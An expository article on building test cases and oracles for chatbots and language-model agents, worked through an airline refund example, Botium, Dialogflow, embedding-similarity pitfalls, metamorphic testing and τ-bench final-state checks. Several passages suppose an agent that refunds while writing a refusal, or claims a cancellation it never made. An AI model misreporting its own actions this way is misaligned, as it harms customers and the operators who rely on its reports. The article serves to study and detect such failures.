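# Test inputs, oracles and environments for conversational AI systems

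## What a test case for a conversation consists of

Software testing means running a program under chosen conditions and checking whether it does what its developers intended. Testers divide this work into test cases. A test case needs something to send to the program (the test input), a way to decide whether the result is right (the test oracle), and a setting in which to run the program (the test environment). The program itself is usually called the system under test.

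A test case for a conversational system (a customer-service chatbot, a voice assistant or an agent built on a large language model) needs the same parts as one for other software, but they are harder to supply. There are many ways to phrase a request and many ways to phrase a correct reply. Suppose a customer asks an airline's assistant to refund a non-refundable ticket. The developer expects the assistant to refuse, give the correct reason and leave the booking unchanged. A person could check all this in a few seconds, but it is much harder to get a program to check it thousands of times and after every change to the software.

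The parts of a test case are easiest to see with an ordinary function. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues of research up to 2012, uses the example of a program that squares its input. The tester sends a number i, reads the output o and applies the rule o = i². For an input of 7, only an output of 49 passes. The environment hardly matters, because the square of 7 is the same whatever the date or the attached database. The oracle also takes little effort to create, since one line of arithmetic covers infinitely many test cases and nobody has to write down the answers beforehand.

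The survey defines its terms more broadly than this example needs. A stimulus is anything that can change the system's observable behavior, including explicit input, configuration settings, the contents of database tables and sensor readings. An observation is anything about the run that a tester can detect and that matters for the test, such as the output, the state of the database afterwards, the running time or the heat given off. An oracle is a function from a sequence of stimuli and observations to true or false. It may be a partial function, with no value for some sequences, so the verdict on a run can be pass, fail or inconclusive.

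### From a function to a conversation

*An Automated Testing Framework for Conversational Agents* (Atefi and Alipour, 2019) applies the division of a test case into input, oracle and environment to conversational systems. The test input consists of utterances that mimic a user's. The oracle determines whether the system behaves as its developers specified, for example by checking whether the agent finished the task or whether its reply was appropriate to the request. The environment is the context of the interaction, such as the vocabulary used, the speed of the conversation or the ambient noise.

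A test can check whether a task was finished by looking outside the conversation. If a user asks a calendar assistant to schedule a meeting, the test can look for the meeting in the calendar. Atefi and Alipour's prototype allowed for such checks alongside its comparison of the reply with an expected reply. Checking whether a reply is appropriate is different, because the test has to judge the words themselves.

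Their examples of environment come mostly from speech. Noise and speed matter for a voice assistant because they can change which words it recognizes in a spoken sentence. A typed conversation has no noise, but it still has an environment, which consists of the records, tools and date that the assistant works with.

Atefi and Alipour saw two main obstacles to fully automatic testing. First, a fluent conversation is hard to formalize. Misunderstanding, clarification and confirmation are all part of natural talk, so a tester can't count every request for clarification as an error. Second, an oracle for natural language has to extract the meanings of utterances and compare them, which makes it hard to build and maintain.

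The trouble with fluency is easier to see in the failures that dialogue researchers call breakdowns. A user remarks that it is hot today, and the system asks for the user's favorite movie genre. Another user asks about the weather and gets some links. A third asks whether the system knows what movie will air on Friday night, and it answers "Yes, yes". Each reply would be fine in some other conversation, but it doesn't fit the preceding turn. A general rule for that fit would have to cover every possible preceding turn.

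The refund request doesn't fit this account, however, because the conversation doesn't break down when the assistant wrongly grants the refund. The conversation is coherent and the customer is happy, but the airline loses the price of a ticket. Even if someone had a complete theory of fluent conversation, the tester would still need another way to check whether the assistant had followed the airline's rules.

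### Two kinds of system under test

What the tester can observe depends on which of two main designs the system uses. The older is the task-based chatbot, which developers build on platforms such as Rasa, Google Dialogflow and Amazon Lex. *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (Clerissi and Micucci, 2026) describes its parts. An intent is a user's possible goal, such as making an appointment. The developer supplies example phrases for each intent, and a language-processing model trained on those phrases assigns each request to an intent. An entity is a type of data the chatbot can recognize, such as a date. When a request lacks a required value, the chatbot asks for it ("On which date?"), which developers call slot filling. Intents are linked into flows, the paths a conversation can take. An intent can also trigger actions, which are either plain-text replies or code that acts outside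 the chatbot, such as by creating an event in Google Calendar. If no intent matches, a fallback intent asks the user to rephrase.

An airline chatbot of this kind might have an intent for refund requests and an entity for booking references. Once it has the reference, ordinary program code looks up the fare and either grants or refuses the refund, and the customer sees a reply that a developer wrote. Clerissi and Micucci find that chatbots based on language models lack this control. Most of the risk lies earlier, when the chatbot recognizes the intent. It may classify "I want my money back" as a complaint, in which case the code that checks the fare never runs. A tester can catch this error directly because the recognized intent is observable. Botium, a cross-platform testing tool, can fail a test whenever the chatbot recognizes the wrong intent, regardless of its reply.

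The newer design, the language-model agent, has no flows. The developer gives a large language model a policy (written rules for what the system may and must do) and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a set of arguments. At every step the model produces either a message for the user or a tool call, a short piece of structured text such as a request to look up a particular booking. Program code around the model runs the call and adds the result to the conversation. The model may then make more calls before it produces another message for the user.

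For the airline, the policy might be a few pages of prose, much like a new employee's manual, and the tools would let the agent look up, cancel and refund bookings. Testers have no recognized intent to inspect, and the model writes the refusal itself, so the wording will differ from run to run. The agent can also call the refund tool at any step of any conversation. Unless the tool's own code checks the fare, only the model's application of a written rule prevents a refund that the policy forbids.

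Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, add that the prompt (the text a language model receives) is hard to place in a test case. It specifies the input but also modifies how the program behaves, so rewording the instructions in effect changes the system under test. They also cite evidence that repeated queries can give inconsistent outputs even at temperature zero, a setting that should remove randomness from the model's choice of words. An agent that refuses the refund today may therefore grant it tomorrow, whereas a squaring function always returns the same output for the same input.

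### The refund request as a test case

In the airline example, the customer bought the ticket three weeks ago and flies on Friday. The policy allows refunds on this type of fare only within 24 hours of purchase.

The test input is what the customer writes: a first message asking for a refund, the booking reference when the assistant asks for it, and perhaps a second attempt after the refusal ("my mother is in the hospital, surely you can make an exception"). Unlike inputs to the squaring function, the second and third messages make sense only if the assistant has said certain things in between. Dobslaw and colleagues note that a fixed list of inputs may not be enough for such dialogues.

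The test environment contains the booking record (with its fare type, price and purchase date), the policy, the tools and today's date. If the customer phones, it also includes the audio channel and any noise on the line.

The test oracle has to check that the assistant refused, that it gave the correct reason, and that the booking is the same after the conversation as before. An assistant can meet some of these conditions and fail others. It might refuse but call the refund tool anyway. It might leave the booking alone but tell the customer that the money is on its way. Or it might correctly refuse but falsely say that the flight has already left, and the customer may then not show up on Friday.

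If one field in the booking record were changed so that the customer bought the ticket this morning, the right answer would be the opposite, even though the messages would be identical. The correct reply therefore depends on both the message and the environment, and a test that doesn't specify the date of purchase has no right answer to check against.

### Other ways to divide a test case

The formal standards divide a test case differently. A 2004 definition from the engineering body IEEE, which SEBoK's *Test Cases (glossary)* (2025) reproduces, comes closest to Atefi and Alipour's three parts. It lists test inputs, execution conditions and expected results. imbus' *The software testing technical terms* gives two more definitions. The one from the international standard ISO 29119 lists preconditions, inputs and expected results, with a note that the preconditions include the test environment,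 existing data and the software under test. The one from ISTQB, an organization that certifies testers, lists the same three elements and adds postconditions, which are conditions that must hold after the test.

ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report on testing driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, compares the ISO and ISTQB definitions and treats the difference as having no practical effect on its discussion. For a conversational agent, however, the extra item, the postcondition, is useful. "The booking is unchanged" is a postcondition, and a tester with no field for it may well enter only a sentence of text as the expected result. The ISO standard doesn't force this mistake, since ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2022) explicitly includes messages sent and changes to data in a test's actual result, along with what appears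 on the screen. But testers can easily overlook this when the program's most visible output is prose.

The more important difference is between an expected result and an oracle. An expected result is a prediction made before the test, while an oracle is whatever determines whether the system passed, with or without such a prediction. The two are the same when the test asks for the square of 7. They differ when the assistant should refuse a request, because the developer can predict the refusal but not its wording, which could take any of a thousand forms.

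Dobslaw and colleagues describe a test case under four headings: system under test, goal, oracles and inputs. The system under test consists of the component (say, one agent among several), the model or models that run it, and their configuration. Swapping the model or changing the temperature creates a new system, which may behave differently on the same input. The goal consists of properties, each with its own oracle. The environment has no heading of its own. Links to external tools count as configuration and datasets count as inputs, but the state of the booking database at the start of the conversation doesn't clearly fit under any of the four.

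| In the refund test | Atefi and Alipour | ISO 29119 | Dobslaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's messages | Test input | Input | Input |
| Booking record and date | Test environment | Precondition | No heading of its own |
| Model version and settings | No heading of its own | Precondition | System under test |
| Refusal, reason, unchanged booking | Test oracle | Expected result | Oracles, one per property |
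| Purpose of the test | No heading of its own | Test objective | Goal |

A team that follows any one of these schemes may overlook what it leaves out. With the 2025 taxonomy, a team will notice when a new model version has replaced the old one unannounced, but could still forget to reset the database between runs. With Atefi and Alipour's scheme, it is more likely to miss the model change than the reset. Test cases in practice are often cruder than any of these schemes suggest. Dobslaw and colleagues found that in two popular open-source tools, Promptfoo and DeepEval, a test case is a single input paired with an expected output, plus one or more measures for checking properties.

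No division of a test case into parts determines where the system under test ends and its environment begins. *A Structured Approach to Test Case Definition with an Exemplary Illustration*, which reports that only 38 of 267 papers on software testing formally defined "test case", gives an example. A telephone company wants to check the charge for a call that starts at 23:55 on Sunday, at the weekend rate, and ends at 00:05 on Monday, at the regular rate. The tester can draw the boundary in four places. The widest system under test is the whole process, starting from the raw call records, and the narrowest is the charge calculation alone.

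The airline's refund tool raises the same issue. If the tool's own code rejects refunds on non-refundable fares, the booking stays unchanged even when the agent tries to refund it. The safeguard worked if the tool is part of the system under test, but if the tool is part of the environment and the test is about the agent, the agent broke the policy and the test should fail. Either choice is acceptable, but the tester has to make it before reading the verdict.

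### The oracle problem

Once the input and the environment are in place, the oracle problem remains. Barr and colleagues describe it as the challenge of distinguishing correct from potentially incorrect behavior for a given input, and they consider it a bottleneck for all of test automation. Researchers had worked on generating test inputs automatically for nearly four decades and made many significant advances, but none of these helps to check the output.

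The term "test oracle" goes back to a 1978 paper by the computer scientist William Howden. By 1981 Howden was describing the oracle as an external mechanism for checking output, such as tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of the requirements. Elaine Weyuker then drew attention to programs for which no such mechanism is available, such as those written to find an answer nobody yet knows. In 1982 she suggested writing a second program for the same job, perhaps a simpler and slower one, and comparing their outputs. As late as 2011, *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl) described the oracle as largely overlooked in earlier work on the foundations of testing.

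Weyuker also observed that a tester can often be sure that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. On his blog DevelopSense, Michael Bolton gives the example of a program that returns 4.2 as the cosine of 72, which must be wrong because no cosine is greater than 1. Atefi and Alipour found that the Google Assistant of 2017 could answer a question about the time in a way that was clearly wrong even to someone who didn't know the time. It answered "OK Google, what time is it?" correctly, but recommended an app when the user said "OK Google" twice before the same question.

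The refund request poses a different problem from Weyuker's. The developer knows that the correct answer is no refund, but recognizing that answer in free text is difficult. Clerissi and Micucci make this point about chatbots in general, whose replies can be hard to predict and can take many forms. It helps to separate the two problems because a remedy for one may not help with the other. For example, a second airline assistant, built independently along the lines of Weyuker's suggestion, would give the tester two refusals in different words and no way to tell whether they agree.

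Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness by comparing an oracle D with an imaginary oracle G that is always right. D(a) means that D accepts the run a, and G(a) means that the run is correct. D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that everything it passes is correct. D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it passes everything that is correct. An unsound oracle misses failures by passing incorrect behavior. An incomplete oracle raises false alarms by failing correct behavior, or leaves correct runs undecided. They note that, in general, an oracle can't be both sound and complete.

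A crude oracle that passes the refund test whenever the reply contains "non-refundable" has both faults. It will pass "Your ticket is non-refundable, but I've made an exception and sent you the money". It will fail "I'm sorry, this fare can't be paid back", even if the rest of the reply gives the correct reason and the booking is untouched.

Howden's later work, from 2008, deals with imperfect oracles by using ones that can judge only some results. A necessity oracle can show that a result is wrong but can't confirm that it is right. For a program that merges two sorted files, such an oracle could check that the length of the merged file equals the sum of the two input lengths. A wrong length proves there is a bug, but the right length is only weak evidence that the merge is correct. A sufficiency oracle does the reverse, confirming some correct results and giving no verdict on the rest.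 Howden also showed how to combine the two into a hybrid that returns valid, invalid or unknown.

For the refund request, "the booking is unchanged" is a necessity oracle. A sufficiency oracle would be "the booking is unchanged and the reply matches, word for word, a refusal that the developer has approved for this case". Together, they fail every run that changes the booking, pass every run that leaves it unchanged and gives an approved refusal, and leave all other runs unknown. The unknown group may be nearly empty for an intent-based chatbot, whose refusals come from a short list, but for a language-model agent it will contain almost every run that leaves the booking unchanged, including both good and bad runs. Deciding what to do with these unknown runs is largely what makes up the oracle problem for conversation.

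Barr and colleagues point out that when no automatic method is adequate, the last source of oracle information is a human, who may know informal expectations and norms that nobody wrote down. Bolton objects to the focus on correctness itself, because output is correct only relative to some model or principle, and a correct result may still be deeply unsatisfactory to the user. A curt refusal that gives the right reason is an example. Bolton wants testers to treat an oracle as something that can reveal problems but cannot prove that a program works. This seems right, but an automated test still has to return a verdict, so someone must decide which problems count and how a program will find them.

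There are three ways to decide whether a run passes. The first is to measure how closely the reply matches an expected reply or the system's reply in another run. The second is to ignore the prose and check the booking, the tool calls or the recognized intent. The third is to give the conversation and the policy to a judge, either a person or another language model. These methods can disagree about the same run. If the assistant writes a perfect refusal but issues the refund anyway, the run passes a text comparison and fails a check of the booking, while the judge's verdict may well depend on whether the transcript includes the tool calls.

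## Comparing a reply with an expected reply or with another reply

The simplest automatic oracle for a conversation is a list of acceptable replies. The developer writes the list once, and a program compares every reply with it. The comparison takes very little computation and always gives the same result for the same reply. When a test fails, the developer can see exactly which words differ.

Fixed expectations also suit checking whether a change to one part of a chatbot has unintentionally altered another part, which takes up much of a tester's time. For this purpose, the expected reply only has to be one that the developer was happy with before the change, even if a better reply is possible.

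### A scripted test in Botium

Botium's *Technical Reference* describes the format of the convo file, a plain text file that holds a test. The first line names the test. After that, #me marks a message to the chatbot, and #bot marks the expected reply. For the refund request, the file would contain the customer's request, the chatbot's question about the booking reference, the reference, and the refusal.

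Written this way, the file allows only one wording per message. To allow more, the developer replaces the text with a label and lists the wordings in a second file, the utterances file. Each wording of a customer message becomes a separate conversation, so the chatbot has to handle both "I want my money back" and "refund please". A chatbot reply passes if it matches any of the wordings listed for it.

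A setting determines what counts as a match. According to Botium's *User Manual*, the default comparison ignores case and lets an asterisk stand for any text. An entry that reads "\*non-refundable\*" therefore recreates the crude oracle of the previous section, with both its faults. Other settings require the exact text or accept any reply that contains it. An exclamation mark in front of an entry means that the reply must not match it, which is useful for listing promises the assistant should never make, such as "your money is on its way". If the developer leaves the #bot part empty, any reply passes.

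To check the recognized intent as well, the developer adds a line with the keyword INTENT and the name of the expected intent. A similar line sets a minimum confidence score for the recognized intent. These checks work only if the chatbot's platform returns the intent to Botium, as Dialogflow does.

The text check and the intent check complement each other. If the chatbot takes "I want my money back" for a complaint, the intent check fails and shows the cause. If someone rewords the refusal but forgets to update the utterances file, the intent check passes and the text check fails. This is a false alarm, which a developer can quickly fix by adding the new wording to the file.

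Long lists have a price. With ten wordings for each of three customer messages, Botium will run 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 conversations. The number grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so Botium also lets the tester use only the first wording of each message or a random selection. (Botium can generate some test files by itself too, by following every button that the chatbot offers.)

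### A recorded test in Dialogflow

Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building such assistants, lets the developer record a test conversation instead of writing one. Google Cloud's *Test cases* explains that the developer chats with the assistant in a simulator, checks that it behaves correctly at each turn, and saves the conversation. A later test run sends the same customer messages again and compares the new conversation with the saved one, turn by turn. This is a regression oracle, which treats an earlier version's behavior as correct and reports any change.

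In Dialogflow's older test format, a reply with different wording only produces a warning, because wording often varies when nothing else has changed. The test fails if the assistant recognizes a different intent or moves to a different page (a state of the conversation). It also fails if a value the developer chose to track, such as the type of fare, is missing or wrong. In the newer format, the developer edits a list of expectations. These can cover the reply, intent and page at each turn, as well as the tools the assistant used, so the format can also test language-model agents.

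Suppose a developer adds "I want my money back" to the example phrases for the complaint intent. The refund test fails on the next run, although nobody has changed it. The screen shows the old and new conversations side by side, and the first turn has the wrong intent. This kind of comparison doesn't require anyone to decide what makes a good refusal, and it is hard to improve on for a chatbot that picks its replies from a short list.

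If the change was deliberate, a developer using the older format can click "Save as golden" to make the new conversation the standard for later runs. If the developer doesn't read the conversation first, any mistakes in it become part of the standard.

If an agent words each refusal afresh, an exact match with an expected reply will fail nearly all of its correct refusals. An intent check is not an alternative for a language-model agent, which has no intent to check. Clerissi and Micucci report from earlier experiments that Botium, and two test generators that build on it, have trouble automatically producing oracles more flexible than these two.

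### Comparing meanings with word vectors

Atefi and Alipour designed their prototype to compare meanings instead of wordings. It adds a check, assert_equivalent, to Python's standard library for unit tests. One of their examples compares "hello" with "hi". In another, a test requests an alarm from a clock agent and compares the answer with the expected reply "You're alarm set of six a.m.", which contains two writing errors. An exact match would fail every correctly written answer, but a comparison of meanings might well accept one.

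The prototype relies on word vectors. A program such as word2vec reads a large body of text and gives each word a list of numbers, in such a way that words with similar surroundings get similar lists. The prototype averages the vectors of all the words in the reply, does the same for the expected reply, and checks how similar the two averages are. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

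cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The prototype treats two utterances as equivalent if the cosine is above a threshold, which is 0.5 unless the developer changes it.

A simple example shows what can go wrong. Suppose every word has a vector of length 1, and the vectors of different words are at right angles. The developer expects "Your ticket cannot be refunded", and the assistant replies "Your ticket can be refunded". The sentences have five words each and share four. The dot product of the two averages is 4/25 and each average has length 1/√5, so the cosine is (4/25) / (1/5) = 4/5. The reply passes even though it means the opposite of what it should. If the assistant instead replies "Sorry, that fare is non-refundable", the cosine is 0 because the sentences share no words, so a correct refusal fails.

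The problem is less severe with real vectors, because related words are not at right angles. "Fare" is fairly close to "ticket" and "non-refundable" to "refunded", so the correct refusal should score above 0. But "can" and "cannot" also appear in similar contexts, which raises the wrong reply's score too. If the cosine between those two words is 0.5, that score rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

Averaging word vectors also ignores word order, and better vectors can't fix this. "We refund the tax but not the fare" and "We refund the fare but not the tax" have the same average, so their cosine similarity is exactly 1.

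### How older similarity scores compared with human ratings

Three years before the prototype, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) compared scores of this kind with human opinion in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*. They tested three measures that dialogue researchers had borrowed from other fields and three that use word vectors. BLEU, from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that a reply shares with a reference reply. METEOR, also from translation, accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. ROUGE, from summarization, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. The embedding average, one of the word-vector measures, takes the cosine between averaged word vectors, as in the toy case.

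The human opinions came from 25 volunteers in a computer science department, who rated replies from 1 (not appropriate) to 5 (very reasonable). The conversations came from two collections, one of casual exchanges on Twitter and one of technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. For each collection, the volunteers saw 20 conversations with five candidate replies each: one written by a person, three generated by different dialogue models, and one taken at random from elsewhere in the collection. After excluding two volunteers who agreed too little with the others, Liu and colleagues computed how closely each measure's ranking of the replies matched the human ranking. In the table, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

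| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, sequences of up to two words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, sequences of up to four words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half of the volunteers against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the automatic measures had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings on Ubuntu. The highest correlation on Twitter fell from 0.36 to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words, a change that hardly affects what a reply means.

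The main problem was that a casual remark has many good replies. In one example, someone suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active", and a model's reply is "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both are reasonable, but they share no words, so the model's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

These results only partly apply to the refund test. The refund request has one right decision and one right reason, so correct refusals resemble each other much more than good answers to a movie invitation do. Liu and colleagues thought BLEU would probably do better in constrained tasks, though they hadn't tested this. They also suggested that word-vector measures mostly capture whether a reply is on topic. This is the bigger concern for the refund test, because a reply that wrongly grants the refund is still on topic.

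### Newer measures and negation

Most current tools use an embedding model instead of averaging word vectors. The model is a neural network that converts the whole text into a single vector, so word order can affect the result. The tools still usually finish by computing the cosine similarity of the two texts' vectors and comparing it with a threshold.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested nine of these models on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Cosine similarity to the original ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 for a paraphrase that human raters considered almost equivalent, and from 0.93 to 0.97 for a simple negation. Eight of the models scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same score.

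The polar bear sentence makes the models look worse than they are on average. Cao also used a large collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, and compared each pair's score with the score between the first sentence and its negation. The models scored the second sentence as closer to the first than the negation was in 77% of pairs rated 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and in about half of pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8. An oracle that gets the order wrong in nearly a quarter of the easier cases is still unreliable for checking replies about refunds.

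Other work has found the same weakness. In one example from *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), the negated reference answer scored nearly as close to the original reference answer as the model's conclusion did. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one with "may" and the other with "may very well". Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

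In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested the default thresholds in software frameworks. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models, includes a grader that accepts an answer if its cosine similarity with a reference answer is at least 0.8. Its design is much like that of the 2019 prototype, with better vectors and a stricter threshold. On Frias's test pairs, the grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model.

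Frias also examined a tool already in use for detecting when a rewritten instruction had changed in meaning. An instruction to withhold a study drug and the same instruction with "administer" in place of "withhold" had a cosine similarity of 0.96, far above the tool's cutoff of 0.60. The tool approved all 56 instructions with altered meanings, as well as all 15 faithful rewrites.

The results were even worse than for negation when an alteration changed "must" to "should" or changed a quantity. The altered instruction then usually scored higher than the faithful rewrites. A refusal that gives the refund limit as 48 hours instead of 24 contains this type of error.

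Frias's explanation fits the toy case well. Reversing an instruction usually takes a change of one or two words, whereas restating it faithfully can replace nearly all of them. One measure of this overlap is the number of different words two sentences share, divided by the number of different words in the two combined. In Frias's texts, this was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. In the toy case, it is 4/6, or 0.67, for the wrong reply and 0 for the correct refusal. A score that mostly reflects wording will therefore tend to pass the wrong reply and fail the correct one.

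Embedding models may still be able to represent negation. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept just as many of the original words, the two strongest models scored the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. But the best thresholds for near-copies and loose restatements typically differed by about 0.26, so an oracle with a single threshold can't suit both. Across combinations of five common thresholds, nine model configurations and two tasks, the best accuracy was 70% (averaged over pairs that should pass and pairs that should fail), and the median was barely better than chance.

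The study is small, with ten pairs per condition, labels from one annotator and texts from one language model. Its exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but its results point in the same direction as those from Cao's much larger sample.

Researchers have tried several ways to improve how embedding comparisons handle negation. Cao changed the cosine calculation and left the embedding model as it was. A cosine adds up contributions from each dimension of the vectors, so Cao measured which dimensions best separate paraphrases from negations and gave those more weight. This helped considerably. Cao would use the new weights only for tasks in which negation matters. A search engine, for example, mainly needs to match topics. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead trains embedding models further, on examples of negation and hedging that a large language model wrote.

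Frias's own attempts show why such remedies need testing on separately written texts. Frias tuned one version, which took overlap in wording into account, on one set of texts. It reached 75% accuracy on a second set but only 53% on a third, which came from a separate writing session. A model trained to recognize contradictions, which seems well suited to this task, also did little better than chance on the third set, although that set had only 40 examples.

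Before relying on any similarity score, an airline can collect correct refusals in varied wording, turn each into a wrong reply by changing a word or a number, and run both sets through the oracle. If no threshold separates the two sets, the airline shouldn't use the score to decide whether a test passes. Frias looked at the test suites of four framework components that make such comparisons, and none of the suites included a pair with similar wording and opposite meanings.

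### Relations that need no expected reply

Sometimes a tester doesn't know what the result should be but does know how two results should be related. A squaring program must return the same number for 7 and −7, and a tester can check this without knowing that the number is 49. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation. To use it, the tester runs the program, changes the input to match the rule, runs it again, and reports a failure if the two results break the rule. Chen and colleagues proposed the method for numerical programs in 1998.

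Google Assistant broke a relation of this kind when it recommended an app after a user repeated "OK Google". Saying the phrase twice doesn't change what the user wants to know, so it shouldn't change the type of answer. The relation can't require identical replies to a question about the time, because the correct answer will be different a minute later. The tester must either accept any reply that gives a time or set the clock to the same time for both runs.

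For the refund request, most relations would require the same decision. The assistant should still refuse if the customer makes a typing error, asks in different words or mentions the weather first. At least one relation should require a different decision, because an assistant that refuses everyone will satisfy all the relations that require the same decision. If the tester changes the purchase date to this morning, for example, the assistant must grant the refund.

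Josip Božić and Franz Wotawa applied metamorphic relations to chatbots in 2019. Božić continued the work in 2022 with relations based on an ontology, a structured description of the things in a subject area and their connections. A test generator could use an ontology of fares, for example, to work out which tickets are refundable and so when the refund decision should change. Clerissi and Micucci cite both studies as ways to build an oracle when a chatbot's replies are hard to predict, but left the tool out of their planned comparison because it isn't available to others. Each new subject needs its own ontology, and Guo, Aleti and colleagues (2024) note in *MORTAR* that the approach doesn't generalize well.

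Differential testing applies the same idea to two systems instead of two inputs. The tester sends the same conversation to both, such as the airline's current agent and a version with a new language model, and reads the conversations where their decisions differ. A difference may mean that one of them is wrong, or that the policy is unclear, but it doesn't show which. This method leaves the tester far fewer conversations to read, but it misses cases where both systems make the same mistake.

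### Rearranging a conversation

A single message is fairly easy to vary without changing its meaning, but a whole conversation is harder to vary because what a message means can depend on earlier ones. The MORTAR method varies whole conversations automatically. It starts from recorded dialogues in which one person asks another a series of questions about a short text, and it shuffles, deletes or repeats some of the questions.

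After a shuffle, "he" in "How old is he?" may refer to Bob instead of Alex, so the method must check whether each question still means the same thing. A language model rewrites the question to make sense by itself ("How old is Alex?"), once for the original order and once for the new one. The program computes the cosine similarity between the two rewritten questions and between the language model's answers to them. If the two similarities average at least 0.8, it treats the contexts as equivalent.

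Guo and colleagues then apply four relations:

1. If the context is equivalent, the system's answer must be similar to the answer in the original dialogue.
2. If the context is not equivalent, the system's answer must be different from the original answer.
3. The system's answers to the same question in several equivalent contexts must be similar to each other.
4. Its answers in equivalent contexts must be different from its answers in the other contexts.

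Guo and colleagues count two answers as similar if their cosine similarity is at least 0.6. They chose this threshold because it agreed best with their own judgments of 160 replies.

The MORTAR study tested eight systems, from an open model with half a billion parameters to GPT-5, on 500 dialogues with 7,983 questions. MORTAR reported an average of 4.89 violations per test case, compared with 3.24 for METAL, the better of two older methods that alter only single messages. MORTAR's checks reported a violation 53% of the time for the smallest model and 21% of the time for GPT-5.

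Two of the researchers read 120 of the violations reported by each method and confirmed that 76% of MORTAR's, 61% of METAL's and 49% of those from QAAsker, the other older method, were real errors. About a quarter of MORTAR's reports across all eight systems were therefore false alarms. The share could well be larger for GPT-5, which makes fewer real mistakes to report.

MORTAR also depends on expected replies more than the term "metamorphic" suggests. Its first two relations use the answer from the original dialogue. When Guo and colleagues left out the first relation, reported violations fell by 53%. Leaving out the third or fourth, which compare only the system's own answers, reduced them by about 11% or 12%. Much of the method's benefit therefore comes from reusing each expected answer in many rearranged conversations. This is still valuable because it produced 3,500 new test cases from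 500 dialogues without anyone writing new answers.

### Where relations fail

A system that is consistently wrong can satisfy every relation. A squaring program that returns 48 for both 7 and −7 passes. So does an airline assistant that allows customers 48 hours to ask for a refund instead of 24. It refuses to refund a ticket bought three weeks ago, however the customer phrases the request, and it refunds one bought this morning. A ticket bought 30 hours ago would expose the mistake, but only if the tester has an expected result to compare with the reply.

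Some relations also don't hold in particular contexts. METAL inserts random words on the assumption that they won't affect the answer, but it turned "What is a gene?" into "What is Pear a gene?", and the system reasonably talked about genes in fruit. In another test, METAL replaced "who" with the name of the World Health Organization. In the airline example, a remark about a sick mother should make no difference under the given policy, but it should if the policy allows exceptions for family emergencies. A tester has to check each relation against the policy before using it.

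MORTAR's check for equivalent contexts deals with part of this problem. On 141 hand-labeled questions, it correctly identified 96% of the equivalent contexts but only 76% of the non-equivalent ones. Simply asking the same language model whether the contexts were equivalent identified just 4% of the non-equivalent ones.

The third difficulty is that comparing two replies, like comparing a reply with an expected reply, requires a test of whether they mean the same thing. MORTAR's most common false alarms came from long answers. In one case the expected answer was "In their home", and the system gave the same information in a full sentence with the people's names and the county. The cosine was 0.56, so a correct answer failed.

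MORTAR is also likely to treat some contradictory replies as consistent. Its embedding model, gte-large-en-v1.5, was one of the nine that Cao tried on the polar bear sentence, and it gave the sentence and its negation a cosine similarity of 0.95. If an agent tells one customer that a ticket can be refunded and another that it cannot, the two replies may well count as consistent at a threshold of 0.6.

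A tester can avoid this last difficulty by applying the relation to something other than the text. To test the rule that a rephrased refund request must get the same decision, a program can check that the booking ends up in the same state both times. The program doesn't need to read the replies, which can differ in wording.

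## Checking what the system did instead of what it said

Comparing the state of the booking also works with a single run. If the developer knows what the database should contain after the conversation, a program can check that it does, without reading any of the replies. This kind of oracle is called a final-state check.

The main argument for checking what a system did is that its words are poor evidence of its actions. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Veritas* that an agent can tell a customer it has canceled a booking when it hasn't, and that checking the database would reveal this. In the refund test, a perfect refusal would pass a text comparison even if the assistant had already issued the refund.

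A final-state check also does not depend on wording. A curt refusal, a long apology and a refusal in Spanish all leave the booking as it was. Testers have no threshold to tune or list of phrases to update, and two runs that end in the same state always get the same verdict. The check also targets the most expensive mistake, because the airline loses money from the refund itself, not from odd phrasing.

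Atefi and Alipour did a small check of this kind when they searched the user's calendar for a meeting. The best-known larger check comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for comparing systems.

### How τ-bench reaches a verdict

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks for customer-service agents. The airline database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 13 tools, six of which can change the database. Each test has five steps:

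1. A program loads the initial database, which is the same for every run of the task.
2. The agent converses with a simulated customer (another language model, which follows a written instruction that the agent can't see) and calls tools as it sees fit.
3. When the conversation ends, the program takes the task's list of correct database changes, which a person wrote in advance, and works out the target state they lead to.
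4. It compares the actual database with the target state. Any difference is a failure.
5. If the task lists required strings, such as a price the customer asked for, the program searches the agent's messages for them.

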